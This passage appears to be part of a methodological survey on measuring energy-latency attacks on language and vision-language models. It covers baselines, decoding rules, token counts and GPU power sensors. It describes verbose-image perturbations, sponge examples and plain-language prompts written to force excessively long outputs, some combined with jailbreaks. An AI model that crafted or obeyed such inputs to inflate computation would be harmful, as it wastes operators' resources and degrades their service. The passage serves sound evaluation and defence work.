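| Top-k sampling | 8.2 | 293.5 | 35.8 |
| Nucleus sampling | 8.8 | 226.7 | 25.7 |

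They conclude that verbose images are "not sensitive" to the sampling policy, but this holds only for the ranking, since verbose images produced the longest outputs under every rule. The multiplier under beam search is 1.8 times the one under nucleus sampling, a difference as large as many papers report between a new attack and the previous best. Their main results used the rule that gave the lowest multiplier. Sponge samples depended on the rule far more, lengthening BLIP-2's outputs about 2.6 times under nucleus sampling and by at most 5% under the other three rules.

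Random sampling gives an output repeated chances to end. If the end-of-sequence token has probability q at every step and the sampling rule does not exclude it, the share of outputs still running after n steps is (1 − q)^n. If q is 0.2%, 36% of outputs are still running after 512 steps and 13% after 1,024. Greedy search never picks the end-of-sequence token while another token is more probable, so in that case every output would run to the cap.

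Top-k and nucleus sampling both exclude very improbable tokens. Top-k always keeps the same number of candidates, while nucleus sampling keeps more when the model is uncertain. Verbose images are designed to make the model more uncertain, so nucleus sampling may let the end-of-sequence token back into the candidates. That would explain why it gave the shortest outputs, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

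The decoding rule also includes the temperature and any repetition penalty. Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the model samples from them. Feiglin and colleagues ran their open models at a temperature of 1 and left the commercial models on their providers' defaults, and they list this as a limitation because output length can change a lot with temperature. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. It should weaken any attack that traps the model in a loop, so a laboratory result obtained without the penalty may not carry over to a service that uses one. *ChronoPatch* gives readers the detail they need by specifying greedy search without repetition controls.

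Greedy search should give the same output each time for the same input on the same set-up. Sampling requires several runs per input, and the number depends on the model. Feiglin and colleagues ran each prompt four times. For most of their nine models, output length barely changed between runs, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-3-8B and two Llama models it varied by more than 1,000 tokens on a notable fraction of prompts. With only one run on those models, the same prompt could look harmless or severe.

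### What to divide by

Using the original image with the same prompt as the baseline isolates the effect of the changed pixels, but the multiplier can be high just because the ordinary answer is short. *VLMInferSlow* (2025) describes an attack on models whose internals the attacker can't see. In one of its examples, the captioning model GIT wrote "a meal of the day" for a photograph of food, which is 5 tokens. For the altered version, it wrote a 37-token sentence that repeatedly mentioned a glass of water. The multiplier is 7.4, but the output grew by only 32 tokens, too few for any operator to notice.

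Short baselines also make the multiplier unstable. In the table of caps above, BLIP-2's ordinary captions averaged between 7.9 and 8.8 tokens, although no cap was low enough to affect them. That difference of less than one token can change the multiplier by 12%.

Because the cap limits the length of every output, the average baseline answer can't be longer than the cap divided by the multiplier. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) reports that its altered images produced 121.9, 87.2, 9.4 and 6.5 times as many tokens as the originals on different models. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, for instance, a ratio of 121.9 between two averages would require ordinary answers to average 8.4 tokens or fewer. The highest multiplier could therefore belong to the model that is easiest to attack or just to the one with the shortest captions, and the token counts would show which.

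The written prompt matters as much as the picture. Gao and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 the same photograph twice, and it wrote 10 tokens when asked for one sentence and 223 when asked for details. An attack that produced 512 tokens would have a multiplier of 51 against the first answer and 2.3 against the second. The task has a similar effect. With the cap at 512, verbose images multiplied BLIP-2's output by 26 for captions, 42 for answers to questions about a picture and 49 for visual reasoning. In the last two tasks, the attacked outputs were somewhat longer and the ordinary answers were shorter, at about six tokens.

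A request for brevity can inflate the multiplier in the same way. Feiglin and colleagues tested a one-sentence reminder to be concise as a defence. On ordinary prompts, it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average answer from 647 tokens to 51. Under their cap of 5,000 tokens, this raises the highest possible multiplier against that average from about 8 to 98. But an automatic judge rated only 55% of the concise answers as complete, compared with 93% of the original ones. Experimenters who shorten the baseline should check that its answers are still complete, because otherwise some of the measured inflation is just the length that a complete answer needs.

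Random noise is better used as a control than as the denominator of the inflation ratio, because it shows whether any disturbance of the same size would lengthen the output. In the verbose-images experiment, noise changed MiniGPT-4's average output on MS-COCO from 45.3 to 45.2 tokens and BLIP-2's from 8.8 to 9.6, so the optimised pattern caused the long outputs. *ChronoPatch* adds JPEG compression as another control, which is useful because many services compress uploaded pictures. Neither control shows whether an attacker needed to alter the picture.

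### Long answers from plain requests

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *NaturalSloth* that perturbations are "often unnecessary" because someone who controls the written prompt can ask for a long answer. They started from human-written prompts for several kinds of attack, then used a system of several AI agents to produce many more. The prompts look harmless and set impractical, pointless tasks. They consistently caused excessive output in a wide range of open and commercial models, and the effect was stronger when they were combined with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safety training.

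For *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin and colleagues used GPT-4o to write more than 300 prompts for each of nine strategies. Some prompts specify a length, such as 1,200 trivia questions in one response. Others ask for an endless poem, the full text of a public-domain book, or a sum worked out one addition at a time. They tested nine models, six open and three commercial, with 100 prompts per strategy and four runs per prompt. Their baseline was 100 ordinary prompts from OASST2, a public collection of conversations with assistants.

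All nine models wrote longer answers to these prompts than to the ordinary ones, and many outputs ended at or near the cap. Outputs hit the cap most often when the prompt explicitly demanded length or used up tokens quickly, for example by having numbers written out in words. On most models, answers to the ordinary prompts rarely exceeded even the lowest threshold of 1,000 tokens, but GPT-5's averaged 1,933. Under the 5,000-token cap, its multiplier could therefore never exceed 2.6, while Claude Sonnet's could reach 16 because its ordinary answers averaged 310 tokens. This difference is one reason to prefer the cap-saturation rate to a multiplier when comparing models.

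When a prompt asked for every item in a vast category, the models refused between 45% and 93% of the time, usually briefly. When a prompt explicitly demanded a certain length, several models declined and then wrote thousands of tokens anyway. Either dropping all refusals or assuming they were short would therefore give the wrong average.

These results conflict with a conclusion by Li and colleagues, who added phrases such as "Answer it endlessly." to ordinary questions. They saw only modest increases in length and inferred that models don't naturally write excessively long answers without optimised prompts. On Llama2-13B, the phrase raised the average from 298 to 541 tokens, while their optimised attack reached 7,439. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues tested weak plain-language prompts. A question with a short answer still has one when the prompt asks for an endless answer,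 but writing 1,200 trivia questions takes thousands of tokens.

A plain request for a long answer makes it possible to split the multiplier into two factors:

adversarial / ordinary = (plain long request / ordinary) × (adversarial / plain long request)

For Llama2-13B, the overall factor of 25 splits into 1.8 × 13.8, so the optimised text appears to account for most of the inflation. If a plain request had reached the cap by itself, the second factor would have been about 1 and the optimisation would have added nothing to the length. The split therefore depends on how strong the plain request is, and a fair test should use the strongest one available.

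For images, the single example from MiniGPT-4 suggests that the second factor can be small. The model's detailed description of an ordinary photograph had 223 tokens, and its outputs for altered photographs averaged 321 under the cap of 512. If 223 is typical, altering the pixels makes the output about 44% longer than asking for a detailed description does.

Image attacks still have a use, because a plain request for a long answer works only if the attacker can write the prompt, and anyone who reads the prompt can see the request. An altered picture can lengthen the answer to a prompt that somebody else wrote, such as a fixed instruction to caption every upload in one sentence. The right baseline in that case is the original picture with the same prompt. If the attacker also writes the prompt, a large multiplier over a short caption is little evidence of the perturbation's value, since the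 attacker could have asked for a long answer and skipped the 1,000 rounds of optimisation.

### A procedure for the three settings

The experimenter should fix all three settings before running any adversarial input, so that the results can't influence the choice.

1. Write down the exact prompt and task, and who controls each part of the input. If the attacker controls only the image, keep the service's own prompt in every run.

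2. Copy the decoding rule from the service that the claim is about, including temperature, the limits on sampling and any repetition penalty. If the claim isn't about a particular service, use greedy search and one common sampling rule, and report them separately.

3. Run the ordinary inputs under a generous cap and look at their lengths. If more than about 1% of them hit it, raise the cap or choose a task with shorter answers. If they average fewer than about 20 tokens, add a second prompt that asks for a detailed answer, because a multiplier over a very short caption will be large and unstable.

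4. Choose the main cap. For a claim about a service, this is the service's own limit. Add at least two others, each double the one before, and run the same adversarial images under all of them. If the multiplier doubles each time, report the output as a share of the cap and give the multiplier only with the cap beside it.

5. Run four kinds of input under identical settings: the original, the original with random noise of the same size as the perturbation, the adversarial version, and the original with the strongest plain request for a long answer. The original is the denominator. If the attacker can't change the prompt, the plain request still shows how long the model will write when somebody asks it to.

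6. With a sampling rule, start with at least four runs per input and add more if the lengths differ widely between runs. Keep refusals and failed attacks in the data.

7. For each kind of input, publish the average and median token counts, the number of runs, and the share of runs that hit the cap. With 100 independent runs, a measured share of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between attacks need many more runs.

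## Counting tokens, and why equal counts can cost different amounts

Once the prompt, decoding rule and length cap are settled, the token count is the easiest result to record. The model's software already stores it as a whole number, so it needs no power sensor and has no measurement error. It also depends very little on hardware, since a faster GPU produces the same 400 tokens sooner. However, tiny numerical differences can change a model's text from run to run. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) saw this even under greedy search in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, an energy study on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, so repeated runs are still worthwhile.

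Token count also tracks energy use and latency well on one fixed set-up, as the roughly linear results from Gao and colleagues suggest. If that holds, the attack that produces clearly longer outputs also uses more energy and takes longer, so two attacks can be ranked without measuring power. Readers can check this against the tables in the same paper, which list tokens, seconds and joules for every condition.

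### Getting the count right

An experimenter should count the tokens as the model generates them, because converting the output text back into tokens can give a different total. Many software libraries return the prompt and the answer as one sequence. When they process several requests together, they also add padding to the shorter answers. Neither the prompt nor the padding belongs in the count.

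Counting the end-of-sequence token makes a difference only when answers are short. BLIP-2's ordinary captions averaged 8.8 tokens, so counting one more token in every output would lower its multiplier from 25.7 to about 23.

Hidden reasoning tokens also belong in the count, and they have to be measured because a model can stop reasoning before it reaches its cap. Vellaisamy and colleagues recorded reasoning and answer tokens separately while raising the cap on reasoning 16-fold, from 64 to 1,024 tokens. The energy Qwen3-8B used per request rose only about 7.5-fold on a set of maths problems and 4.3-fold on a set of science questions.

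Under beam search, the best token count is the length of the one answer the model returns, reported with the number of beams. With five beams, BLIP-2 used 1.46 joules per returned token on altered photographs, compared with 1.14 under greedy search. Generating five candidate answers took only 29% more energy per returned token, presumably because each step loads the model's weights once for all of them. Counting the tokens of all five would greatly overstate the energy used.

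Models also split text into tokens differently. Across the 11 models that Ma and colleagues tested, the median coding prompt was 16 to 18 tokens long. Each model's chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, added 5 to 40 more. These differences matter little within one model, because the same tokenizer is used for both sides of the ratio, but 500 tokens may represent different amounts of text in different models.

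### One experiment in three units

The table below shows results for the MS-COCO photographs from the verbose-images experiment, with the cap at 512 tokens. The last two columns show the average latency and energy for the altered photographs, each divided by their average token count.

| Model | Tokens, original and altered | Token multiplier | Latency multiplier | Energy multiplier | Milliseconds per token | Joules per token |
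|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 and 318.7 | 31.8 | 24.4 | 42.8 | 16 | 1.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 and 226.7 | 25.7 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 35 | 1.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 and 140.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 44 | 2.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 and 321.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 209 | 6.6 |

Three of the four models behave as the formula F + c × N predicts. The fixed term F makes their latency and energy multipliers smaller than their token multipliers. The gap is largest for BLIP-2, which has the shortest ordinary answers.

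BLIP's energy multiplier exceeds its token multiplier, which can't happen if each caption uses a fixed, positive amount of energy plus the same amount for every token. The excess comes from a difference in average power. Dividing energy by latency gives about 45 watts for the original photographs and 79 for the altered ones, so the energy multiplier was 1.75 times the latency multiplier. The GPU may have drawn less power in the short runs, or the sensor may have missed some of it. An ordinary BLIP caption took only a fifth of a second, while Vellaisamy and colleagues note that NVML's power readings on H100 and H200 GPUs are averages over a full second. Gao and colleagues used an older A100, so that figure may not apply. If each ordinary token had used the same 1.3 joules as the adversarial ones, BLIP's energy multiplier would have been about 32.

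The random-noise control shows how unstable latency is with such a short baseline. BLIP generated 10 tokens for both the original photographs and the same photographs with noise, but the average latency was 0.21 seconds for the originals and 0.17 seconds for the noisy versions. Using the noisy photographs as the baseline would raise the latency multiplier from 24 to 30 but hardly change the token multiplier.

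### Two models with the same language model

Although InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use Vicuna-7B and ran on the same type of GPU, each MiniGPT-4 token took 4.8 times as long to generate and used 2.9 times as much energy as an InstructBLIP token. MiniGPT-4 used more energy on an ordinary 45-token answer (330 joules) than InstructBLIP used on a 140-token answer to an altered photograph (316 joules).

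Startup time doesn't explain the gap, since a straight line through MiniGPT-4's two averages puts it at about one second out of 67. Average power was 31 watts for MiniGPT-4 and 51 for InstructBLIP, both a small fraction of what an A100 can draw, so the GPU was probably idle for much of each MiniGPT-4 run, perhaps waiting for the main processor to send it work. The paper doesn't give a reason for the gap, but Gao and colleagues have published their code, so anyone repeating the measurement can compare the two models' numerical precision and generation settings.

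MiniGPT-4's published standard deviations are also hard to reconcile with a linear relationship between energy and output length. Its output lengths for altered photographs had a standard deviation of 223 tokens. At about 6.5 joules per token, the standard deviation of the energies should have been at least 1,400 joules, but the paper lists 353. BLIP's figures are consistent with its energy per token. The paper doesn't define these standard deviations, so the mismatch could come from averaging the energy over groups of images before calculating its standard deviation. Without an explanation, it is safer to apply the linear relationship to averages than to single images.

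Calculating the time or energy per token can also reveal mistakes. In a test of whether images made for one model work on another, Gao and colleagues list BLIP as taking 10.2 seconds and 316 joules to write 48.5 tokens. That is 211 milliseconds per token, thirteen times BLIP's usual figure and almost exactly MiniGPT-4's. In a neighbouring row, BLIP's per-token figures match InstructBLIP's. Both rows probably describe a model other than BLIP, which token counts alone would not have shown.

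### The same model at the same length

Outputs with equal token counts can take different amounts of energy or time, even on the same model. Four sets of altered photographs in the paper made BLIP-2 generate about 140 tokens on average.

| Altered photographs | Tokens | Latency (seconds) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised only for uncertainty | 139.5 | 4.65 | 194 |
| Pixel changes limited to 4 instead of 8 | 141.5 | 4.63 | 187 |
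| Made for InstructBLIP | 140.1 | 3.91 | 166 |
| Made for MiniGPT-4 | 140.9 | 3.81 | 154 |

The set with the highest energy use took 26% more energy than the set with the lowest. Average power stayed between 40 and 43 watts, so almost all of the difference came from speed. The machine or its software probably ran at different speeds on different occasions, since nothing about these pictures should make BLIP-2 generate tokens more slowly.

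The same thing probably explains an odd result on ImageNet. When Gao and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes from 8 to 16, BLIP-2's outputs grew from 251 to 273 tokens, but latency fell from 10.3 to 9.5 seconds and energy from 399 to 381 joules. The run with a limit of 8 took 41 milliseconds per token, while the runs with limits of 2, 4, 16 and 32 took between 33 and 35. At the rates of those other runs, 251 tokens would have taken about 8.5 seconds and used about 340 joules, both less than in the run with a limit of 16. On MS-COCO, latency and energy do not fall in this way.

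The paper's main ImageNet result for BLIP-2 also comes from the slow run, so its energy figure may be about 15% too high. The token count is more reliable for this result.

### Fixed costs and a growing context

Some departures from proportionality come from the way models work and would remain with perfect instruments. The August 2026 study by Vellaisamy and colleagues measures two of them. They ran five text models on single H100 and H200 GPUs and read the GPU's energy counter at the start and end of each run. Dividing the earlier cost formula by N gives

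energy per token = F / N + c

so this figure falls as the output grows, even though the request uses more energy. In the results below, Llama-3.1-8B's output grew from 10 to 512 tokens, about 51-fold, on an H200.

| Load | Energy per token (joules) | Energy per request (joules) | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, prompt of 512 tokens | 6.0, falling to 4.9 | 60, rising to 2,490 | 41 |
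| Sixteen requests, prompts of 2,048 tokens | 7.6, falling to 1.4 | 76, rising to 716 | 9.4 |

With the same model, GPU and token multiplier, the energy multiplier is 41 in one case and 9.4 in the other. The longer prompt and GPU sharing together explain the difference.

Vellaisamy and colleagues fitted straight lines to these measurements and published the errors, which are largest for short outputs. For Llama-3.2-1B handling one request, the line overestimates the energy of a 10-token output by 39% but is within 0.3% at 512 tokens. Dividing the line's estimate for 512 tokens by its estimate for 10 gives a multiplier of 33, while the measured energies give 46, almost entirely because the line overestimates the short output.

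At much greater lengths, the cost per token stops falling and starts to rise. The KV cache grows with every token, so later steps involve more memory traffic. If step i costs a + b × (P + i), where P is the prompt length, the total over N steps is

cost = F + (a + b × P) × N + b × N × (N + 1) / 2

The last term grows with the square of the output length. Results for Llama-3.2-3B on an H200, with 512-token prompts run in batches of sixteen, show how large it can become. The multipliers are relative to the 128-token output.

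| Output tokens | Energy per token (joules) | Energy per request (joules) | Token multiplier | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.337 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.455 | 466 | 8 | 11 |
| 4,096 | 0.945 | 3,870 | 32 | 90 |
| 8,192 | 1.600 | 13,100 | 64 | 304 |

Increasing the count eightfold from 128 to 1,024 tokens multiplies the energy by 11, while increasing it eightfold again to 8,192 multiplies the energy by 28. The formula fits well because energy per token rises almost linearly. A line through the first and last rows gives 0.958 joules per token at 4,096 tokens, close to the measured 0.945.

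Energy therefore grows by a smaller factor than the token count only when outputs are fairly short, such as those under the 512-token cap of the verbose-images experiment. For an attack that runs to a cap of several thousand tokens, the energy multiplier can be several times the token multiplier. The rise would probably be smaller on a commercial service, because these runs used standard attention code. On an H100, the faster FlashAttention-2 routine cut the same model's energy per token by between 13% and 52%.

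### Inputs that take up many tokens

A longer input increases the energy a request uses regardless of output length, sometimes more than proportionally. For Llama-3.2-1B on an H100 with a batch of eight requests, Vellaisamy and colleagues measured 34 joules for prefill and one output token with 512-token prompts, and 687 joules with 4,096-token prompts, which is 20 times the energy for eight times the input.

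Those were text prompts, but the pattern should be similar for images, because image tokens go through the same prefill. The amounts will differ, and the vision encoder adds computation of its own. The models in the verbose-images experiment shrank every picture to at most 384 by 384 pixels. Newer models accept larger pictures and may turn one into thousands of input tokens. This raises F for both the original and altered pictures, so two models with equal token multipliers can have quite different energy multipliers just because one splits pictures into more tokens.

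### When the text itself changes the cost

In ordinary decoding, a model whose whole network processes every token uses about the same energy per token whether or not the text makes sense. In speculative decoding, by contrast, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. The kept tokens share a single loading of the main model's weights, so predictable text uses less energy per token.

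Ma and colleagues tested five kinds of drafter on 11 models. With one request at a time, the best drafter for each model saved a median of 54% of the energy used during decoding. When gemma-4-31B-it wrote code, energy per token fell from 12.65 to 2.91 joules.

The saving depends on the text. One drafter for a coding model had 5.9 tokens accepted per check on code, but 2.0 to 3.0 on conversation. With 64 requests batched together, it cut energy use by 51% on code but increased it on conversation. Several drafters had about 30% fewer tokens accepted on Romansh, a language absent from their published training data, than on English.

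Ma and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs, but their results suggest that attacks would differ. They warn that a model forced to continue past the end of its answer repeats itself, and that drafters predict repeated text cheaply. An attack that traps a model in a loop should therefore produce unusually cheap tokens. Verbose images, whose optimisation favours uncertain and varied tokens, should push the other way. If fixed costs are small, the effect is roughly

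energy multiplier = token multiplier × (accepted per check, ordinary ÷ accepted per check, adversarial)

If an adversarial input multiplies the output tokens by 8 and an ordinary answer has three tokens accepted per check (invented figures), the energy multiplier is 4 for a looping output with six tokens accepted per check and 16 for a rambling one with 1.5. On a service that uses speculative decoding, the experimenter should record the accepted tokens per check for both the ordinary and adversarial inputs. The GPU also uses energy on rejected proposals, which are not included in the output count.

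The energy use of mixture-of-experts models also depends on the text. These models divide part of the network into many "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. Different tokens use different experts, and the GPU has to load the weights of each one. When Ma and colleagues replaced the drafted tokens with random or repeated ones before the check, the energy changed by less than 3% on Qwen3-8B, which has no experts, but by up to 52% on GLM-4.7-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model.

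Expert routing also makes some models use more energy for the same number of tokens. In tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues, OLMoE-1B-7B used 22.5 joules per token when handling one request with a 10-token output, while Llama-3.2-1B used 2.4, although both apply a similar number of parameters to each token. Part of the ninefold gap probably comes from the software. Ma and colleagues found that a standard serving optimisation, which launches the GPU's many small operations together, cut GLM-4.7-Flash's energy use from 8.0 to 2.1 joules per token.

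### Higher cost without extra length

Some inputs increase the time or energy a computation takes without making its output longer. The original paper on sponge examples, by Shumailov and colleagues, started from the observation that inputs "of the same size" can need very different amounts of time and energy, as quoted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). An image classifier is the clearest case because it returns a label and generates no tokens.

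Many classifiers turn every negative intermediate value into zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) reports that one such chip roughly halved energy use on average. A sponge example leaves fewer zeros to skip. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes this loss of zeros as a way to increase the number of operations per input.

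Adversarial inputs increase the energy use of classifiers only modestly. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) measured the share of non-zero activations in ResNet-18, a common classifier. The share was 59% for ordinary photographs, 67% for earlier sponge examples and 71% for nearly uniform pictures, which take almost no effort to make. If energy use were proportional to that share, the best attack would increase it by 20%, but on hardware that multiplies zeros like any other number, the attack would add nothing.

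Some reported increases for language models are much larger. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) puts the original result at roughly 30 times the energy and latency, and describes one input that increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Translation systems generate text token by token, so longer outputs may explain part of those increases.

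The verbose-images experiment is a partial test because it included sponge samples optimised to enlarge a model's intermediate values. On BLIP-2, they used 1.34 joules per token, compared with 1.42 for verbose images and 1.51 for NICGSlowDown, the other older attack. The sponge samples used more energy than the originals because they produced more tokens, while the energy per token was no higher. This is expected on an A100 because, according to Müller and Quiring, its support for skipping zeros applies to the model's weights, which no input can change.

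### When a token count is enough

Token counts are enough to support claims about output length or reaching the cap, and combined with token prices they also give the bill. They can also rank two attacks by energy or latency if both ran on the same model with the same decoding rule, software and GPU, and if the counts differ widely. The spread among BLIP-2's 140-token runs suggests treating a difference of less than about 25% as a tie. Verbose images are well above that threshold on BLIP-2, with 2.2 times the tokens and 2.1 times the energy of NICGSlowDown.

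When two attacks produce similar token counts, the one with more tokens can use less energy. On InstructBLIP, NICGSlowDown produced slightly more tokens than sponge samples (93.7 and 92.7) but used 4% less energy. The energy difference is too small to show which attack is worse, and the token counts don't show it either.

Changing the decoding rule can produce a larger reversal. On BLIP-2, NICGSlowDown under beam search produced 306 tokens and used 452 joules, while verbose images under greedy search produced 324 tokens and used 368 joules. Both took 8.9 seconds. The attack with fewer tokens used 23% more energy because beam search extended five answers at once, so the GPU drew more power.

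Ranking models by their token multiplier can be badly wrong about how much energy an attack adds. Verbose images multiply the token count by 32 on BLIP and by 7 on MiniGPT-4, but each altered photograph adds about 400 joules on BLIP and 1,800 on MiniGPT-4. An operator who wants to limit electricity use should therefore protect MiniGPT-4 first.

An experimenter with access to the GPU can check how well token count predicts latency and energy on a particular set-up. With speculative decoding turned off, the experimenter forces ordinary inputs to produce several fixed lengths between the baseline's and the cap, then plots latency and energy against length. Repeating one of the lengths at the start and end of the session shows how much the machine drifts. If a few adversarial inputs measured in the same session fall on the same curves, the curves can convert all the other token counts into seconds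 and joules. If they lie above the curves by more than the drift, the inputs are raising latency or energy in some way other than length, and every adversarial input needs its own measurement. A service that uses speculative decoding needs separate measurements with it turned on, using the actual adversarial outputs, because forced continuations tend to repeat themselves and so understate latency and energy.

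## Measuring GPU energy

In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs Across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured the energy use of 134 configurations of open models. Ranking the configurations by generated tokens instead of by measured energy would have put 18% to 24% of the pairs in the wrong order.

NVIDIA's modern GPUs contain a power sensor that any program can read through NVML, so measuring energy directly needs little equipment. The sensor works well over several seconds of steady activity but badly over a fraction of a second, which is often how long an ordinary caption takes to generate. Researchers seldom report how they dealt with this. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, looked at seven studies that relied on the sensor and found that five mentioned using it without giving a detailed method.

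### The procedure

1. Fix the clock speed and the power limit. A GPU changes its clock speed with load and temperature, which adds variation that has nothing to do with the input. The command-line tool nvidia-smi, which comes with NVIDIA's driver, can lock the clocks and set the limit. If the claim is about a particular service, copy that service's settings instead. Record the driver version too, because the meaning of the power reading has changed between drivers.

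2. Warm up. Run ordinary requests until the time per request and the power stop drifting, and discard those results.

3. Record idle power with the model loaded and no request running. Wait for the reading to settle, log it for about 30 seconds, and do the same at the end of the session.

4. Measure the run. Read NVML's cumulative energy counter just before the request and just after the GPU has finished, or log the power throughout and add it up.

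5. Repeat, alternating ordinary and adversarial inputs so that any drift affects both. Yang and colleagues recommend four separate trials with a random pause before each.

6. Report the number of trials and the mean and standard deviation of the joules for each kind of input, along with the durations and the idle power.

Energy measurements will vary somewhat even in a careful set-up. Yang and Armour found that energy use varied by a median of 7% between repeated runs of the same benchmark. The runs used different random seeds, so part of this variation probably came from differences in the text.

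For a stream of requests, they also cut the first 10% and the last 15% of the active period, when the GPU is filling up with work or running out of it. This is unsuitable for a single request because it would remove the prefill.

### From watts to joules

NVML has two relevant functions, and ClusterCockpit's *gpu monitor* script uses both. `nvmlDeviceGetPowerUsage` returns the power in milliwatts. `nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption`, available on newer GPUs, returns a running total in millijoules, so the energy a run uses is the total at the end minus the total at the start.

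With the power reading, the experimenter has to do the adding up. Energy is the integral of power over the run:

energy = ∫ P(t) dt, from the start of the run to its end

A log contains separate readings P₁, P₂, and so on, taken at times t₁, t₂, and so on. The usual approximation averages each neighbouring pair and multiplies by the time between them:

energy ≈ Σ ½ × (Pᵢ + Pᵢ₊₁) × (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

Readings of 80, 100 and 90 watts at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds give 9 + 9.5 = 18.5 joules. The calculation should use the recorded times, because the interval between readings can differ from the requested one by several milliseconds. Reading the sensor more often than it updates only returns the same value.

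The counter is more convenient than the power reading, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested the power reading, so their error figures may not apply to the counter. An experimenter can compare the two by running a steady load for a minute, and can also check how often the counter updates. If it updates every 100 milliseconds, the measurement for a 0.2-second run at 90 watts could be off by 9 joules, half of the run's energy.

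### What the sensor records

Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 hardware generations. They ran a program that switched each GPU between high and low power at chosen intervals, then compared the reported power with the known pattern. For the GPUs they had at hand, they also put a meter between the power supply and the GPU and took 5,000 readings a second.

NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found an error of roughly ±5%, or 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700. On any one card, though, reported power rose almost perfectly in line with true power. A card that reads 5% low does so for both the ordinary and the adversarial input, so the error nearly cancels in the multiplier. It doesn't cancel if the two inputs run on different cards. If the baseline card reads 5% high and the attack card reads 5% low, the multiplier will be about 10%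 too small.

Timing causes larger errors. The reported power is an average over a short window, and on several GPUs the window is shorter than the gap between updates.

| GPU and reading | Time between updates | Period averaged |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | Last 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | Last 25 ms |
| H100, "instant" option | 100 ms | Last 25 ms |
| H100, default option | 100 ms | Last 1 second |
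| RTX 3090, "instant" option | 100 ms | Last 100 ms |
| RTX 3090, default on later drivers | 100 ms | Last 1 second |

On an A100, the power reading leaves out three quarters of every run. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 325-millisecond program four times on this GPU, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

The problem persists on newer hardware. On the GH200, a module that combines a processor with a GPU, the GPU reading was found to cover only the last 20 of every 100 milliseconds. In slides from July 2026, DORSAL (2026), a research group at Polytechnique Montréal, describes energy reporting on the RTX 5090, a more recent consumer card, as not particularly well studied. Anyone using such a card should test the sensor before trusting measurements from short runs.

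### Why the short baseline is the weaker measurement

In a hypothetical example, a GPU idles at 50 watts. The ordinary caption takes 0.2 seconds at an average of 90 watts and uses 18 joules. The adversarial one takes 5 seconds at an average of 150 watts and uses 750 joules, about 42 times as much energy.

Now suppose the reading is an average over the past second, as it is by default on an H100. If the GPU was idle beforehand, the reading climbs only from 50 to 58 watts before the caption ends. Integrating the reading over the caption gives 10.8 joules, which is 40% too low. The energy of the adversarial run is underestimated by only 7%, because the reading matches the actual power after the first second.

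| | True energy | One run each | Caption repeated 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary caption | 18 J | 10.8 J | 17.2 J |
| Adversarial caption | 750 J | 700 J | 700 J |
| Multiplier | 41.7 | 64.8 | 40.7 |

The sensor's delay alone raises the multiplier from 42 to 65. Running the caption straight after an attack reverses the error, because the attack then takes up most of the past second. The caption's measured energy would be about 29 joules, and the multiplier would fall to about 24.

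In the last column, the experimenter generates the caption 25 times in a row, which takes 5 seconds, and divides the measured energy by 25. The slow start now affects only the first of those five seconds. In this example, dropping that second from both runs and multiplying the average power over the rest of each run by its full duration removes the error.

On an A100, the error is random instead. The caption lasts long enough for about two readings, which together cover 50 of its 200 milliseconds. Suppose prefill takes 30 milliseconds at 300 watts and decode takes the other 170 at 53 watts, again totaling 18 joules. If both readings fall in decode, the measured energy is about 11 joules. If one falls in prefill, it is up to 35 joules. The multiplier could be anywhere between 21 and 71.

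Repetition helps here only if the readings fall on different parts of the caption's generation. If generating a caption takes exactly 0.2 seconds, it spans two sensor updates, so the readings would fall at the same points in every repetition. Yang and colleagues tested a repeating 100-millisecond load on an A100 and found that the standard deviation of the error reached 30%. Inserting a few 25-millisecond pauses shifted the load relative to the sensor's updates and reduced the standard deviation to below 5%.

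They recommend repeating the program 32 times or for at least 5 seconds, with eight evenly spaced pauses if the sensor covers only part of the run. The experimenter then discards the readings from the initial rise and shifts the rest in time to match the GPU's activity. On nine workloads, including image classification and a small language model, running the program once and accepting the reported power gave an average error of 39.27%. The recommended method reduced this to 4.89%. Nearly all the remaining error was constant for each card, so it cancels in a multiplier calculated from two measurements on the same card.

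Three details matter when the repeated program is a caption:

- The repetitions must run one after another, because sending them together would measure a batch.
- The pauses use energy too. Eight of them at idle power add about 10 joules in this example, which the experimenter should subtract before dividing by the number of captions.
- Serving software may store the processed form of a prompt and reuse it when the same prompt returns, which is called prefix caching. Repeating a single picture could then skip most of prefill and make the baseline look too cheap. It is safer to turn this cache off or to use a different ordinary picture each time.

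Better measurement of the adversarial run can't make up for a poor baseline. If the errors are independent and not too large, then

relative error of the multiplier ≈ √(relative error of baseline² + relative error of attack²)

An error of 30% in the baseline and 5% in the attack gives about 30%. Removing the attack's error altogether would hardly change that.

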